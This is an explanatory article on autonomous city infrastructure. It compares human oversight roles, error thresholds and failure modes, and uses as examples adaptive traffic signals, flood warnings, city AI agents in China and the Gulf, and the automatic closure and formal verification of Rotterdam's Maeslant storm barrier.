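# Autonomous smart-city infrastructure and its safety failures

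## What is an autonomous city, and how does a reading become an action?

An autonomous city is one whose systems sense, decide and act, to varying degrees, without direct human intervention. Most of these systems are familiar, such as flood barriers, train signals, traffic lights, pumps and power grids. A person may have written the rules years earlier and may be monitoring the system, but a measurement can lead to a physical action before anyone has looked at it.

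The definition used here comes from *Autonomous cities and AI*, a guide published in July 2026 by United for Smart Sustainable Cities (U4SSC), a United Nations initiative. Geray, who wrote it, chairs U4SSC and works at Digital Dubai. He defines an autonomous city in one passage as a self-governing urban system in which algorithms control key infrastructure, and in another, more weakly, as a city whose constituent systems are autonomous to varying extents. The weaker definition is more useful because anyone can check it one system at a time. A city might run its storm pumps unattended, for example, but have a clerk approve every road closure. Geray calls the idea of an autonomous city "largely exploratory", says it does not imply a city without human governance, and treats autonomy as a continuum along which a city can stop at any point. His guide is a framework for assessing systems and provides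 little evidence on how well they perform.

The term is older than the guide. Cugurullo (2020), in *Urban Artificial Intelligence*, applied it to cities where self-driving cars, robots and "city brains" (software platforms that manage urban infrastructure) take over services from people. An ordinary smart city gathers large amounts of data on matters like energy use and traffic. Cugurullo distinguishes the autonomous city by artificial intelligence's emerging capacity to think and act unsupervised. This definition requires AI, whereas in Geray's it is only one means among several. Geray's is the better starting point for questions of safety, because a barrier controlled by one fixed rule can come down on a car just as hard as one controlled by a neural network.

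### Automated and autonomous

An automated system carries out predefined tasks under predictable conditions. Geray's examples are a washing machine cycle, an assembly-line robot and a traffic signal on a fixed schedule. An autonomous system interprets current conditions and chooses an action to suit them, within limits people have set. It may also improve with experience. A traffic system that retimes its signals to match congestion is autonomous in this sense.

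The line between the two is blurry, and whether a system uses AI does not settle it. A system with an AI model has no autonomy if people make every decision, and rules-based control can show limited autonomy without any AI.

Suppose a road dips under a railway line and floods in heavy rain. A sensor measures the depth of the water, and at 15 cm a barrier comes down across each entrance. This is a fixed rule, which anyone can read and which always produces the same action at the same depth. The city could replace the rule with a learned model, which engineers have trained on years of rainfall and water-level records. The model might close the road at 8 cm, a threshold nobody wrote down, because similar storms in the records ended in a flood. Or the city might install an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out its own steps towards a goal. An agent told to keep drivers safe and traffic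 moving could check the weather radar, close the road, redirect the buses and message the fire service.

The Global Cities Hub's *Discussing agentic AI for cities on World Cities Day*, a report on an event, describes the promise of agents that learn, adapt and act without direct human input in traffic control, energy use and public safety. The rules for using agents are still very new. U4SSC's *Artificial intelligence in cities* lists its working group on agentic and physical AI as ongoing, and ITU's *Publications*, the catalogue of the UN's telecommunication agency, dates a first set of good practices for city AI agents to November 2026.

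### The control loop

Geray divides an autonomous system into five components: sensors, perception, decision-making, actuators and a learning module. The underpass has four of them, and a reading passes through them in order. (All the figures are invented.)

The sensor hangs 4 metres above the lowest point of the road. It sends out a pulse of sound, times the echo and reports a distance, say 3.85 metres. Perception, the step that turns raw data into a picture of the surroundings, subtracts that distance from 4 metres and gets 15 cm of water. This assumes that the nearest thing under the sensor is the surface of the water. Decision-making compares the 15 cm with the limit and issues a command to close. The actuator, the part that physically carries out the decision, is the motor that lowers the barrier.

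A learning module would store the record of each flood and adjust the other components. It might learn, for instance, that the water rises faster in autumn, when leaves clog the drain. The basic underpass has no such module. Geray says that not every system has all five components, and one of his examples reads its environment, applies preset rules and never learns from the result.

A few seconds later the sensor measures again. Engineers call this repeated cycle of measuring, deciding and acting a control loop. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it in a 2023 guide to operational technology, meaning programmable equipment that monitors or moves things in the physical world. A sensor sends its measurement to a controller, which compares it with a target value and sends commands to the actuators. NIST's glossary entry *Control Loop* adds that disturbances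 change the process, which produces new sensor signals.

In a closed loop, as NIST uses the term, the output affects the input. A pump that starts when the water reaches 15 cm would fit this description, because pumping lowers the next reading. Lowering the underpass barrier doesn't change the water level, so the controller can send the command, receive an accurate reading of 16 cm, and still have no information on whether the barrier moved. It needs another sensor on the barrier to detect that.

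Loops also differ in speed. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes, and says a control center might collect data from remote equipment every 5 or 60 seconds, for example. If a cloudburst raises the water by 2 cm a minute, the water can rise up to 0.2 cm past the closure threshold before a controller that checks every 5 seconds closes the road, or up to 2 cm if it checks every 60 seconds.

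### Where the person stands

Geray distinguishes four roles for people and scores each one, with higher scores meaning more autonomy. A zero means the system lacks the function. In the underpass, the roles are as follows.

| Role | Score | What happens at 15 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | 1 | The system alerts the control room and recommends closure. An operator decides and lowers the barrier. |
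| Human-on-the-loop | 2 | The system lowers the barrier. An operator watches and can reverse the action. |
| Human-in-command | 3 | The system lowers the barrier under rules and limits that city engineers set beforehand. Nobody takes part in the individual closure. |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | 4 | The system lowers the barrier. Nobody monitors it or can override it while it operates. |

The choice matters more the faster the water rises. Suppose an operator needs four minutes to notice the alert, look at a camera and press the button. In the cloudburst, the road is under 23 cm of water by then. In a slow seep of 1 cm every ten minutes, the delay adds less than half a centimetre, so having a person check first does little harm.

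Most of the dispute over people in automated systems is about how fast a danger grows compared with the time a person needs to respond. NIST says that human oversight and control of a dangerous process are essential in most safety-critical operations. It also says that people may be unable to meet a system's timing requirements reliably, in which case automatic controllers may be necessary. The two statements are compatible as long as the danger grows slowly enough for a person to respond. When it grows faster, the city has to give up either human control or a timely response.

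Geray goes further, claiming that direct oversight by a human in the loop "inherently" mitigates the operational risk. "Inherently" is too strong, because the operator at the underpass reduces the risk only if he is paying attention, has time to act, and has some information about the road besides the number that triggered the alert. Whether operators in real control rooms meet those conditions is an empirical question. For on-the-loop supervision, Geray does require a monitoring link fast enough for the person to intervene in time.

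A driver waiting at the barrier could not tell human-in-command from human-out-of-the-loop, because nobody takes part in the closure in either case. The two differ in who is accountable for the 15 cm figure and whether the system operates within limits that somebody approved and can revise. This accountability is worth having, but it will not help a driver at three in the morning. U4SSC's *Guiding principles for artificial intelligence in cities* leaves a similar gap. Its principle is that people should determine when and how they intervene in a running AI system, which, read literally, allows a city to decide in advance never to intervene.

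One system can also combine several roles. For example, a city could let the flood barrier close by itself but require a person to reopen it. Geray scores perception, decision-making and learning separately. He suggests averaging such scores into a figure for the whole city, weighted if necessary, but warns that the average can hide a weak spot in a critical system. This warning matters more than the average, because a city with nine advisory systems at 1 and an unsupervised flood barrier at 4 has an unweighted mean of only 1.3.

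### Thresholds, errors and the safe state

The 15 cm is a threshold, the reading at which a system acts or raises an alarm. The system can fail in two ways. A false alarm is an alarm or action for an event that did not occur. For example, if a van stalls under the sensor with its roof 2 metres above the road, the subtraction gives 2 metres of water and the barriers drop on a dry street. A missed event is a real danger to which the system does not respond. For example, if the sensor cable snaps and the controller keeps using the last value it received, 4 cm, cars drive into a flood. A missed event also occurs if the controller sends the right command but the motor jams.

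Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the threshold is 15 cm and readings can be off by 3 cm either way, water 17 cm deep may read as 14 cm and leave the road open. Lowering the threshold to 12 cm prevents this, because water at least 15 cm deep will always read as 12 cm or more. But a 9 cm puddle can now read as 12 cm and close the road. Only better information, from a more precise sensor or a second one, reduces both errors together.

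Frequent readings make the problem worse. A sensor that reports every 5 seconds produces 17,280 readings a day. If one reading in a million is far too high, and a single high reading is enough to act on, the barriers will fall needlessly about once every two months.

A false alarm does less harm than a missed flood, because a detour takes minutes and a flood can kill someone. But drivers who have found the barrier down on a dry road several times may start to steer around it, and may then drive into floodwater when the alarm is real.

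A safe state, if one exists, is the condition a system should enter when its readings or parts are no longer reliable. NIST describes safety functions that bring a process to a safe state when it violates predetermined thresholds. A snapped cable doesn't violate a threshold, so designers have to specify separately what the controller does when readings stop arriving or stop making sense. Engineers can also make a barrier fall without power or instructions.

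Some systems have no available condition that is safe for everyone. Closing the underpass is the obvious choice, but drivers already inside must be able to get out, and if the road is the only way to a hospital, closing it creates another danger.

### Five kinds of failure

The hazards Geray lists for city systems include edge cases, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and ripple effects between connected systems. With false alarms and missed events, that makes five ways for an autonomous system to go wrong. They can overlap, since a falsified reading may cause a false alarm or a missed event, but it is still useful to distinguish them because the remedies differ.

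A system that reacts when there is no real event, like the barrier above the stalled van, usually needs a better way to tell a real event from something that resembles one. A system that misses a danger may have a dead or misplaced sensor, a threshold set too high, or a jammed actuator, which a more sensitive sensor would not fix.

Someone can also falsify readings deliberately. NIST's list of possible incidents includes unauthorized changes to alarm thresholds, and false information sent to operators to hide such changes or to provoke a wrong response. An intruder could change the underpass's limit from 15 cm to 150 cm, or feed the controller a steady 3 cm. An operator whose screen shows the same 3 cm would have no reason to step in. An intruder can also time the attack for the worst storm of the year, whereas ordinary faults occur at random.

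A system can also fail outside its design conditions, the range of situations for which engineers built and tested it. The 15 cm threshold assumes that rainwater collects in the dip and stays fairly still. If a water main bursts, it could send a stream through the underpass that is only 10 cm deep but fast enough to knock a pedestrian over. The controller would follow its rule and leave the road open, even though the sensor is accurate and nobody has tampered with the system. An engineer can read a fixed rule like this one and notice that it ignores water speed. In a learned model, the same gap would be in the training data, where it is much harder to find.

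Finally, a system can act correctly and still harm a connected one. Suppose the underpass floods and the barriers close on time, but the diverted traffic blocks the exit of a fire station and delays a fire engine. The underpass log would record a real flood and a successful closure, so anyone checking only that system would find no fault. In larger networks, such effects can spread further. NIST describes a possible chain of failures that begins when a power company loses a microwave link it uses to supervise its grid. A large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance leads to spreading blackouts that can affect water treatment and wastewater systems.

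## Which city systems already act without waiting for a person?

Traffic signals are by far the most common example. In hundreds of cities, a computer adjusts the lengths of green lights every minute or two without anyone's approval. Rotterdam's storm barrier and the earthquake systems that brake trains also act on their own, but rarely. Most of the city platforms and AI agents that governments presented in 2025 and 2026 are less autonomous than traffic signals, because they analyse images or weather data and then send a message to an employee.

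### How signals retime themselves

A conventional traffic signal runs on a fixed plan. Engineers count the traffic, calculate the timings and load them into the controller, perhaps with separate plans for morning and evening. The plans don't adjust as traffic patterns change, and they go out of date by about 3% a year, according to the UK Department for Transport's leaflet for traffic authorities, *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999).

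An adaptive traffic signal system adjusts three timings while it runs. The cycle length is the time a junction takes to give every direction its turn, say 90 seconds. The green split is the share of the cycle that each direction gets. The offset is the delay between a green light at one junction and the green at the next. If cars take 20 seconds to drive between the two, an offset of 20 seconds lets them through without stopping.

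The first traffic-responsive signal systems switched between whole timing plans as traffic changed. The switching often disrupted traffic, and cities did better by changing plans at set times of day. The UK's Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) avoided this disruption with SCOOT, which makes many small changes instead. Wire loops under the road detect vehicles well before they reach a junction. A central computer predicts when they will arrive and what queue they will join, then estimates whether a small change in timing would reduce delays and stops. Each time the lights are due to change, the computer can move the change by 1 to 4 seconds. Once per cycle, it can shift a junction's offset by 4 seconds. Every five minutes, it checks the critical junction in the area and changes the shared cycle length by 4, 8 or 16 seconds to keep that junction about 90% full.

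SCATS, which the government of New South Wales developed in the 1970s, has no such model of approaching traffic. Its detectors are at the stop line and measure the gaps between cars as they cross. McCann, in *A Review of SCATS Operation and Deployment in Dublin*, gives the formula for how full a lane is, the "degree of saturation":

DS = (g − (T − n × t)) / g

Here g is the green time, T the total gap time during that green, n the number of vehicles, and t the average gap at the highest flow the lane has ever carried. Suppose 12 cars cross in a 30-second green with 18 seconds of gaps between them, and t is 1 second. At full flow those cars would have needed only 12 seconds of gaps, so 6 seconds of green were wasted and the lane was 80% saturated.

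SCATS then balances the directions against each other. In one of McCann's examples, phase A has 56% of the cycle and is 82% saturated, while phase B has 44% and is 70% saturated. The computer calculates the effect of moving up to three percentage points of the cycle either way. Giving A three more points would bring the saturations to 78% and 75%. No other option makes the higher of the two figures lower, so the computer makes that change in the next cycle. Saturation also determines the cycle length. In one group of Dublin junctions, the cycle is 100 seconds when the main road is 88% saturated and 120 seconds when it is 96% saturated, and the computer interpolates in between. Neighbouring groups can also join up and share a cycle when traffic between them passes a threshold, which engineers call marriage, and separate again afterwards, which they call divorce.

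SCATS and SCOOT both run on rules that people wrote. A US National Academies review of adaptive signals classifies SCATS as rule-based adjustment and SCOOT as optimisation within tight limits. SCATS updates its record of the highest flow in each lane, but this is one number in a formula that anyone can read, far from a learned model. The newest version of SCOOT, 8AI, adds AI prediction, according to TRL Software's product page, *SCOOT*.

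In Dublin, the central SCATS computer sets every timing except the safety timings, such as the time pedestrians get to clear the road and the pause between one green and the next, which the controller at the junction enforces. Bad timings from the central computer can therefore cause a traffic jam, but they should not be able to give two conflicting directions a green light.

### What signals do when detectors fail

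Traffic signals have an unusually good fallback because the older technology still works. If a Dublin junction loses contact with the central computer, it runs on its own timings or on plans stored in the roadside controller. If the detectors are faulty, engineers can put the junction on a fixed-time plan. Since 1996, SCOOT has been able to replace data from a broken detector with historic data, and since 1998 it has also been able to estimate traffic on a road with no detector.

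Historic data is a good substitute for live detector readings when traffic is normal, but not when something unusual happens, which is when an adaptive system is most useful. In a 1993 trial in Toronto, SCOOT cut delays by 14% on average but by 61% after a baseball game. If the detectors around the stadium had been out of service that evening, historic data from ordinary evenings would not have reflected the crowd.

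The fallback also depends on a person or a machine detecting the fault. SCATS raises an alarm if a detector's highest flow of the day falls too far short of its record. This should catch a dead loop, but a loop that starts undercounting after the morning peak could pass the check for that day. Controllers that learn their timings from data handle missing sensors less well than either of these systems.

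The Department for Transport says SCOOT does not need an operator's constant attention, and that the fault system can call out a repair contractor while the control room is empty. A signal network can therefore move from human-on-the-loop by day to human-in-command at night without any software change. People can also reduce the system's autonomy. McCann reports that Dublin commonly fixes the cycle length on main routes during peak hours, which leaves the computer less freedom to adjust the signals.

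### Water: a valve can act, a reservoir waits

Stormwater control follows the same loop, but the conditions change more slowly. Suppose a basin that holds 8,000 cubic metres is half full, and a storm is forecast to bring 6,000 more, so 2,000 would spill over. A controller that measures the water in the basin and in the sewer below it can open the outlet valve while the sewer has room and release those 2,000 cubic metres before the rain starts. The controller closes the valve when the sewer fills. In a combined sewer, which carries rain and sewage in the same pipe, this method also keeps sewage out of the river by holding water back until the treatment works can take it.

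A fixed rule is enough for a stormwater basin, where a wrong forecast does little harm because nobody needs the water. Mistakes matter more with a drinking-water reservoir. In Ningbo, in eastern China, the city may run short of water if operators release too much before a typhoon that then turns away, but the reservoir may have no room for the flood if they release too little.

Global Times' *Chinese cities turn to AI forecasts, smart radar networks* describes Ningbo's flood control in 2026. A learned model forecasts the flood and recalculates every five minutes how much each reservoir should release. Dispatchers still decide how to adjust the releases across 16 reservoirs. A complete flood scenario for the Yongjiang basin now takes five to ten seconds instead of five to ten minutes, so dispatchers can compare many options before deciding. This measured gain in speed doesn't yet show how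 much flooding the city has avoided.

Shenzhen's flood warnings are simpler still, because they follow fixed rules. 深圳市气象局's *深圳市气象灾害风险预警工作指引（2026年版）* (2026), the weather bureau's guidance on risk warnings, lists a rainfall threshold for each subdistrict. In Fubao it is 35 mm in half an hour, 45 mm in an hour or 80 mm in three hours, and the listed risk is flooding in an underpass at the Binhe–Yitian interchange. The rules produce a risk map that the city is trying out with the officials responsible for each area. People at the bureau revise the thresholds once a year, as they did after reviewing the damage of 2025.

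### City platforms and AI agents

A "city brain" gathers data from many departments in one place. 江 (2021), in *大屏帮大忙 彻夜心不慌*, reported from the control room of one in Shanghai's Putuo district during Typhoon In-fa. Water sensors in basements and other underground spaces raised alarms automatically, but staff used an app to pass each alarm to the local subdistrict, which sent someone to the site and reported back. Hong Kong's planned AI city brain has a similar purpose. The government wants departments to spot risks earlier and prepare for them, and aims to have a first interface for extreme weather before the 2027 storm season (unwire.hk, *港府 AI 城市大腦工作組首開會 擬 2027 年風季前推極端天氣介面*, 2026).

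AI agents are supposed to go further, and the best-known claim concerns Long Xiao Er, the urban-governance agent of Shenzhen's Longgang district. Simon Zhou, a vice-president at Huawei, told a company summit in 2026 that before Typhoon Noul the agent analysed over 740,000 on-site images, identified more than 900 abnormal incidents and sent over 2,800 early warnings. His account appears in an article with a promotional tone on Airport Technology, a trade site. The article cites no government record or outside check of these numbers, so they remain claims by a company that sells such systems.

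Even if all these numbers are right, they only measure activity. Evaluating the agent would require knowing how many of the 900 incidents were real, how many real ones it missed, and what staff did with the warnings. The warnings went to front-line staff, and in Zhou's own example no gate, pump or barrier moved until a person acted, although Zhou says the agent has moved the city towards "automated response". Longgang had a similar warning system before the agent. In 2022, *以城市智能中枢，驱动智慧城市和数字政府建设*, an article on the People's Daily website (人民网), described a district platform that analysed waterlogging in real time and sent out warnings.

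One machine in Longgang acts on people directly. In March 2026 the district put a robot traffic officer in the middle of a junction, as 星岛头条's *深圳AI机械交警当值 繁忙时间路上指挥交通* (2026) reported. Its arms move in step with the traffic lights, and when its cameras detect a rider without a helmet, it gestures at them and blows a whistle without anyone's approval. A mistaken whistle briefly embarrasses a rider, which may be why the city was willing to start there. The robot does not control the lights, and it is still a pilot.

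"Unmanned" drones can still need many people to run them. Shenzhen's emergency bureau has 44 staff to operate 40 drones, according to *TPHCM*, a Sài Gòn Giải Phóng report on a visit by Ho Chi Minh City officials.

Guangzhou's agents mostly do office work. At the same Huawei summit, the city said it had 20 active agents and planned to reach 50 by the end of the year. One serves 26,000 public servants. Another handles the public hotline and has cut the time it takes to pass a request to the right department from an hour to seconds. It forwards requests without waiting for a person, but the department still has to carry out the work, such as repairing a road. Futian, another Shenzhen district, built its "AI Digital Employee 2.0" on the open-source agent OpenClaw. China Daily's *Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency* (2026) credits it with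 "autonomous decision-making", again for work inside government departments. The national plan is more ambitious. Nine Chinese ministries want cities to have governance agents by 2030 and to use AI in allocating emergency resources, according to unwire.hk's *內地 9 部門推 AI 城市治理 鼓勵大灣區率先探索* (2026).

In the Gulf, Abu Dhabi comes closest to having a platform that controls equipment. Gulf News describes a central traffic platform connected to 922 signals and more than 1,500 cameras. It analyses data from over 30 sources to "activate response plans automatically" and informs drivers through 122 electronic message boards. The article does not specify what the plans contain, so they could involve anything from changing a message board to something much more consequential, such as holding 50 junctions on red. Abu Dhabi also has an AI-equipped car that looks for fallen trees and broken signals, but it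 only reports what it finds.

Saudi Arabia's national command centre coordinates repairs to things like damaged roads. Mohammed Ashgar, chief executive of the country's Center for Monitoring City Operations, told the Huawei summit that under the old arrangements officials often could not tell whether anyone had fixed a reported problem. As with the underpass controller described earlier, no sensor confirmed the result of a command, though here the command went to a repair crew rather than a machine.

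The table classifies these systems by Geray's four roles, based on published descriptions of who acts. Two of the classifications remain open.

| System | How it decides | Role of people | What it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOOT and SCATS signals | Fixed rules | On the loop, or in command when nobody is watching | Traffic lights |
| Shenzhen rainfall warnings | Fixed rules | In the loop | Nothing |
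| Ningbo reservoir forecasts | Learned model | In the loop | Nothing; dispatchers change the releases |
| Longgang typhoon agent | AI agent | In the loop | Nothing; staff get warnings |
| Longgang robot officer | Signals drive the gestures, AI vision triggers the whistle | On the loop at least | Its arms and a whistle |
| Guangzhou hotline agent | AI agent | Not stated | Nothing physical; it routes tickets |
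| Abu Dhabi traffic platform | AI, type not stated | Not stated | Response plans and possibly signals |

The systems with the most control over physical equipment are also the oldest and simplest. A traffic engineer can predict how SCOOT will behave because it can only change the lights by a few seconds at a time. An agent that reads images and plans its own steps has no comparable limit unless someone builds one, and so far cities have mostly limited agents by not letting them control physical equipment.

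Labels can also overstate a system's autonomy. Wise's case study *AI-driven urban transformation and autonomous systems in Budapest, Hungary*, which accompanies Geray's guide, lists the city's waste collection as "machine only". But Wise also lists waste management under human-machine cooperation and says that human workers handle exceptions and maintenance. For traffic, Budapest's AI makes recommendations and operators make the final decision.

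### Do these systems help?

The evidence is best for traffic signals, and much of it is old. According to the Department for Transport's leaflet, SCOOT cut delays by 23% in Worcester and 30% in Southampton compared with signals that respond to traffic but do not coordinate with each other. In São Paulo in 1997, it cut delays by 20% in one area and 38% in another compared with the existing fixed plans. On average, SCOOT is estimated to cut delays by about 12% compared with up-to-date fixed plans and 20% compared with typical ones.

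If an up-to-date plan causes 100 hours of delay, SCOOT would cause 88 on average. That is 20% less than under a typical plan, which would therefore cause 110 hours. So of the 22 hours that SCOOT saves a typical city, 10 come from replacing stale timings, which the city could also do by counting its traffic again. Cities rarely keep this up, and updating Toronto's plans would have taken an estimated 30 person-years. Much of SCOOT's benefit comes from automating maintenance that people neglect.

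None of this evidence is fully independent, because the leaflet encourages authorities to buy SCOOT and the department paid for part of its development. ITS International's *TfL expands SCOOT adaptive traffic management* reports a more recent average for London of 12.84% less delay and 4.6% fewer stops across 600 junctions. These figures come from modelling that the article describes as validated, and the delay figure is close to the 12% from the 1990s.

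The National Academies, which does not sell traffic systems, is more cautious in its review. It found that different designs do not always perform very differently on the street, and it found no hard evidence that systems which predict traffic do better than those which react to it, or that faster adjustment always helps. SCATS is the only one of the ten systems reviewed that is purely reactive and has no traffic model, yet it is among the most widely used. *Who We Are*, a page from its owner, Transport for NSW, claims more than 65,000 intersections in 33 countries. The lack of evidence for prediction matters because prediction is the selling point of the new AI versions. TRL Software advertises typical delay reductions of 15%, but it lists that figure among the benefits of SCOOT 7, the version before the AI was added, so the figure cannot show what the AI contributes.

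All of these studies measure delay, but not how often the signals make a harmful decision or how they perform with a tenth of the detectors broken.

The evidence for platforms and agents is much thinner. The most relevant outcome comes from the Longgang platform of 2022, which used AI to find junctions where e-bike riders went without helmets so that police could send officers there. The People's Daily site reports that helmet use rose from 79% to 92% and that the rate of deaths and injuries fell by nearly 30% over a trial period. Injuries are the right thing to measure, but the article doesn't compare the results with those of a district that lacked the system, and the officers at the junctions may have caused most of the improvement. Wise reports a 15% cut in energy use and a 10% fall in transport emissions for Budapest, among other figures, but gives no method and lists organisations as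 references rather than documents that readers could check.

Failures get less publicity. In an opinion piece, Rossant describes Columbus, Ohio, which won a $40 million federal smart-city competition. By 2020, he says, traffic was still congested and the systems did not work together. He blames technology that reacts to problems instead of anticipating them, and recommends "sentient cities" that predict and adapt. He runs a conference on that subject in Riyadh. His figures for the successes, such as 15% shorter travel times in Singapore, have no sources either.

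## Why did Rotterdam let a computer close its storm barrier?

The Maeslant Barrier is a pair of floating gates near the mouth of the New Waterway, the shipping channel that connects Rotterdam to the North Sea. Each gate is 210 metres long and 22 metres high. The gates normally sit in docks on either bank so that ships can pass. During a storm surge they close off the channel and protect about two million people.

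A computer closes the gates when it predicts water more than 3.0 metres above NAP near Rotterdam, or more than 2.9 metres above it near Dordrecht, a city further inland. NAP is the Dutch reference level, roughly the average level of the North Sea. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs the barrier, says on its *Maeslant Barrier* page that closing takes no human intervention in principle, but a team watches whenever a flood is expected and can step in. In Geray's terms, this is human-on-the-loop. The software follows fixed rules and contains no learned model or AI agent.

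The designers chose a computer to operate the barrier because they thought people would make too many mistakes. A person would have time to decide whether to close it, since a surge appears in the forecast well before it arrives.

### The argument from human error

In *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance*, a Delft dissertation funded by Rijkswaterstaat, Mooyaart (2025) traces the automatic closure to a design rule that allowed the barrier to fail once per 1,000 times it had to close. The building consortium decided in 1989 that the whole procedure had to be automatic to avoid failures from human error.

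CGI, which built the software that makes the decision, says it is "scientifically proven" that a person fails once in every 1,000 decisions, but names no study. Mooyaart confirms the reasoning without giving this number. The closest match is in THERP, a 1983 handbook of human error rates that the nuclear industry uses. *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact on the Maeslant barrier's Non-Closure* (Waasdorp, 2025), a Delft master's thesis, draws on its rates, which run from 0.001 for a highly trained operator detecting something simple to 0.6 for an untrained one diagnosing a complex fault. One in 1,000 is therefore close to the best a person can do on an easy task. Deciding whether to shut a major port during a storm is harder, so CGI's figure probably understates human error, which strengthens its conclusion.

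A closure fails if the decision is wrong or the machinery breaks. When both probabilities are small, the total is roughly their sum:

P(failure to close) ≈ P(wrong decision) + P(machinery fails)

If a person who errs once in 1,000 times makes the decision, those errors alone use up the whole allowance for failure, leaving none for a broken pump or other mechanical fault. CGI says the software could wrongly leave the barrier open at most once in 100,000 times, which uses 1% of the allowance and leaves 99% for the machinery.

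This sum applies when the system needs a person's approval. If a person steps in only after the system fails, the failure rate is instead multiplied by the fraction of failures he cannot fix. If the automatic closure fails once in 100 times and a technician fixes half of those failures, the total falls to one in 200. A technician who could make the barrier less reliable if it needed his approval can therefore make it more reliable by fixing failed closures, as long as he does not interrupt a closure that is going well.

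### From forecast to closed gates

*A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) describes the three computer systems that operate the barrier. BOS, the decision and support system, determines whether and when to close it. BesW, the control system, runs the pumps, valves and dock doors, and sends commands to BesL, which drives the gates in and out of the channel. Each bank has its own BesW and BesL.

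According to CGI, BOS uses readings from weather stations and buoys to recalculate the expected water levels every ten minutes. *Assessing the role of a probabilistic model for guiding storm surge barrier* (Trace-Kleeberg, Saman and colleagues) gives the forecast levels that trigger each stage.

| Forecast level above NAP | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2.3 m | The computer switches from "at rest" to "operational" |
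| 2.6 m | The operational team comes to the barrier |
| 3.0 m at Rotterdam or 2.9 m at Dordrecht | The barrier closes |

When the gates close depends on the Rhine's flow. If the river carries less than 6,000 cubic metres per second, they close when the sea passes 2 metres above NAP. If it carries more, they close at slack tide, the brief pause when the current reverses, which leaves room behind the barrier for the river water.

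Ships have to clear the channel before the barrier closes. Traffic controllers enforce this under strict protocols, but Waasdorp notes that ships or harbour authorities can delay a closure for economic reasons. He puts the chance of such a delay at about one in 1,000 for a closure that matters.

BesW then floods the docks and opens their doors. It registers a door as open only when at least two limit switches indicate that it is. The gates float, and a machine called a locomobile pushes each one into the channel while BesW adjusts the water in the gate's compartments to keep it balanced. Once the gates are in position, more water flows into the compartments and the gates sink to the bottom within two hours. They rest only lightly on the sill so they can rise again quickly if something unexpected happens.

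*Eerste daadwerkelijke sluiting Maeslantkering goed verlopen* (2007), a control-room report in the Dutch trade magazine H2O, describes how BOS waits for the control system to report that it has finished one command before sending the next. The underpass controller described earlier had no such confirmation.

After the storm, pumps empty the compartments, the gates float up and the locomobiles pull them back into their docks. Mooyaart adds that in some storms the gates have to float up before the storm is over to let river water out, and then sink again.

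### Three storms in 26 years

The barrier opened in 1997 and first closed for a storm on the night of 8 November 2007. A computer closed it while nearly 20 specialists stood by in three teams. The water on the sea side reached 3.16 metres above NAP. H2O mentions only the usual 3-metre rule, but according to Trace-Kleeberg and colleagues, the forecast first exceeded the regular thresholds in December 2023. A lower threshold must therefore have applied in 2007.

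Dutch Water Sector reported that Rijkswaterstaat lowered the threshold to 2.6 metres during storm Eleanor in January 2018 to test the barrier in stormy conditions. People effectively decided on that closure by changing the threshold, and the computer carried it out.

The closure during storm Pia, just after 22:00 on 21 December 2023, was the first at the regular threshold. MacErlean (2024), in *World's largest storm surge barrier closes for first time during storm*, called it the first storm closure, but there had been two earlier ones.

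Three successful closures are weak evidence of reliability. A barrier that failed one time in ten would still have a 73% chance of closing three times in a row. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 100 times, Rijkswaterstaat would need about 300 consecutive successful closures. The agency also runs a test closure every year before the storm season, but a test in calm weather shows little about how the gates behave in heavy seas.

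### Checking the software without waiting 2,000 years

Testing could not prove that BOS was reliable either, because CGI estimates that this would have taken at least 2,000 years. The developers therefore also used formal methods, which describe a program mathematically so that people can reason about its behaviour or have a tool check it.

An ordinary test runs a program on selected cases. In formal verification, engineers build a mathematical model of all the states a system can be in and the steps between them. They write a property that should hold, and a tool checks it against the whole model. In an example from Beers and colleagues, a traffic light must never turn red twice without turning green in between. This is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. A liveness property means that something good eventually happens, such as the light turning red after someone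 presses the red button. If a property is false, the tool can produce a counterexample, a sequence of steps that breaks it.

The BOS developers specified the system's behaviour in a formal language called Z and checked its communication in another, Promela. Programmers then wrote the C++ code from the Z specification without proving that the two matched. Some years later, Madlener and colleagues compared the code with the specification for one component, "Determine Excessive Water Level", and found discrepancies. Beers and colleagues, who recount this, do not say whether any of the discrepancies could have affected a closure. Even harmless ones matter, because a proof about the specification applies to the running program only where the code follows the specification.

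Beers and colleagues ran their own verification of BesW. Its design document contains 15,000 lines of low-level control code, which no one had formally checked before. They translated it into a model with 4.98 × 10¹⁴ states. At a million states a second, a tester would need almost 16 years to see them all.

The team checked 40 properties, and 36 held immediately. Others held after the team refined the model or the property. For example, the experts expected certain gates in the dock door to open whenever the water in the dock fell below −2.4 metres. Counterexamples showed that this was true only if the gate's ball joint was lowered and the gates were not already open. One property was fundamentally wrong.

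The modelling also exposed a fault in the design document. When pumps malfunction, BesW can switch on more pumps than the electricity budget allows. Ordinary tests could easily miss this because it happens only after other equipment has failed, so it would occur during a closure that already had problems.

The verification has limits, despite the word "complete" in the paper's title. The model uses a small set of representative water levels and leaves out some combinations of broken pumps and valves. It also omits the data protocol between BesW and BOS and assumes that BOS sends its commands in a logical order. Rijkswaterstaat keeps the model confidential for national security, so outsiders can read the properties but cannot repeat the check.

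Rijkswaterstaat wants such models because it is replacing the software. In 2007, H2O reported that the control system would need replacing between 2012 and 2015. The agency's tender document, *BESW 2030* (2025), now schedules the work for 2025 to 2030.

### How likely is the barrier to fail?

Engineers estimate this with a fault tree. They start from an unwanted event, such as the barrier not closing, and work backwards through its possible causes until they reach individual parts and actions whose failure rates they can estimate. *Maeslant Barrier*, a Rijkswaterstaat presentation (Walraven, 2019), describes a tree with 9,000 basic events that fills about 1,600 pages. The agency updates it twice a year.

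According to the presentation, a pump fails to start 8.6 times in a million attempts and breaks down 3 times in a million running hours. Its chance of failing during an eight-hour closure is therefore about 33 in a million (8.6 + 3 × 8). The barrier has 60 such pumps, so the chance that at least one fails is about one in 500, and the gates can still work without a few of them.

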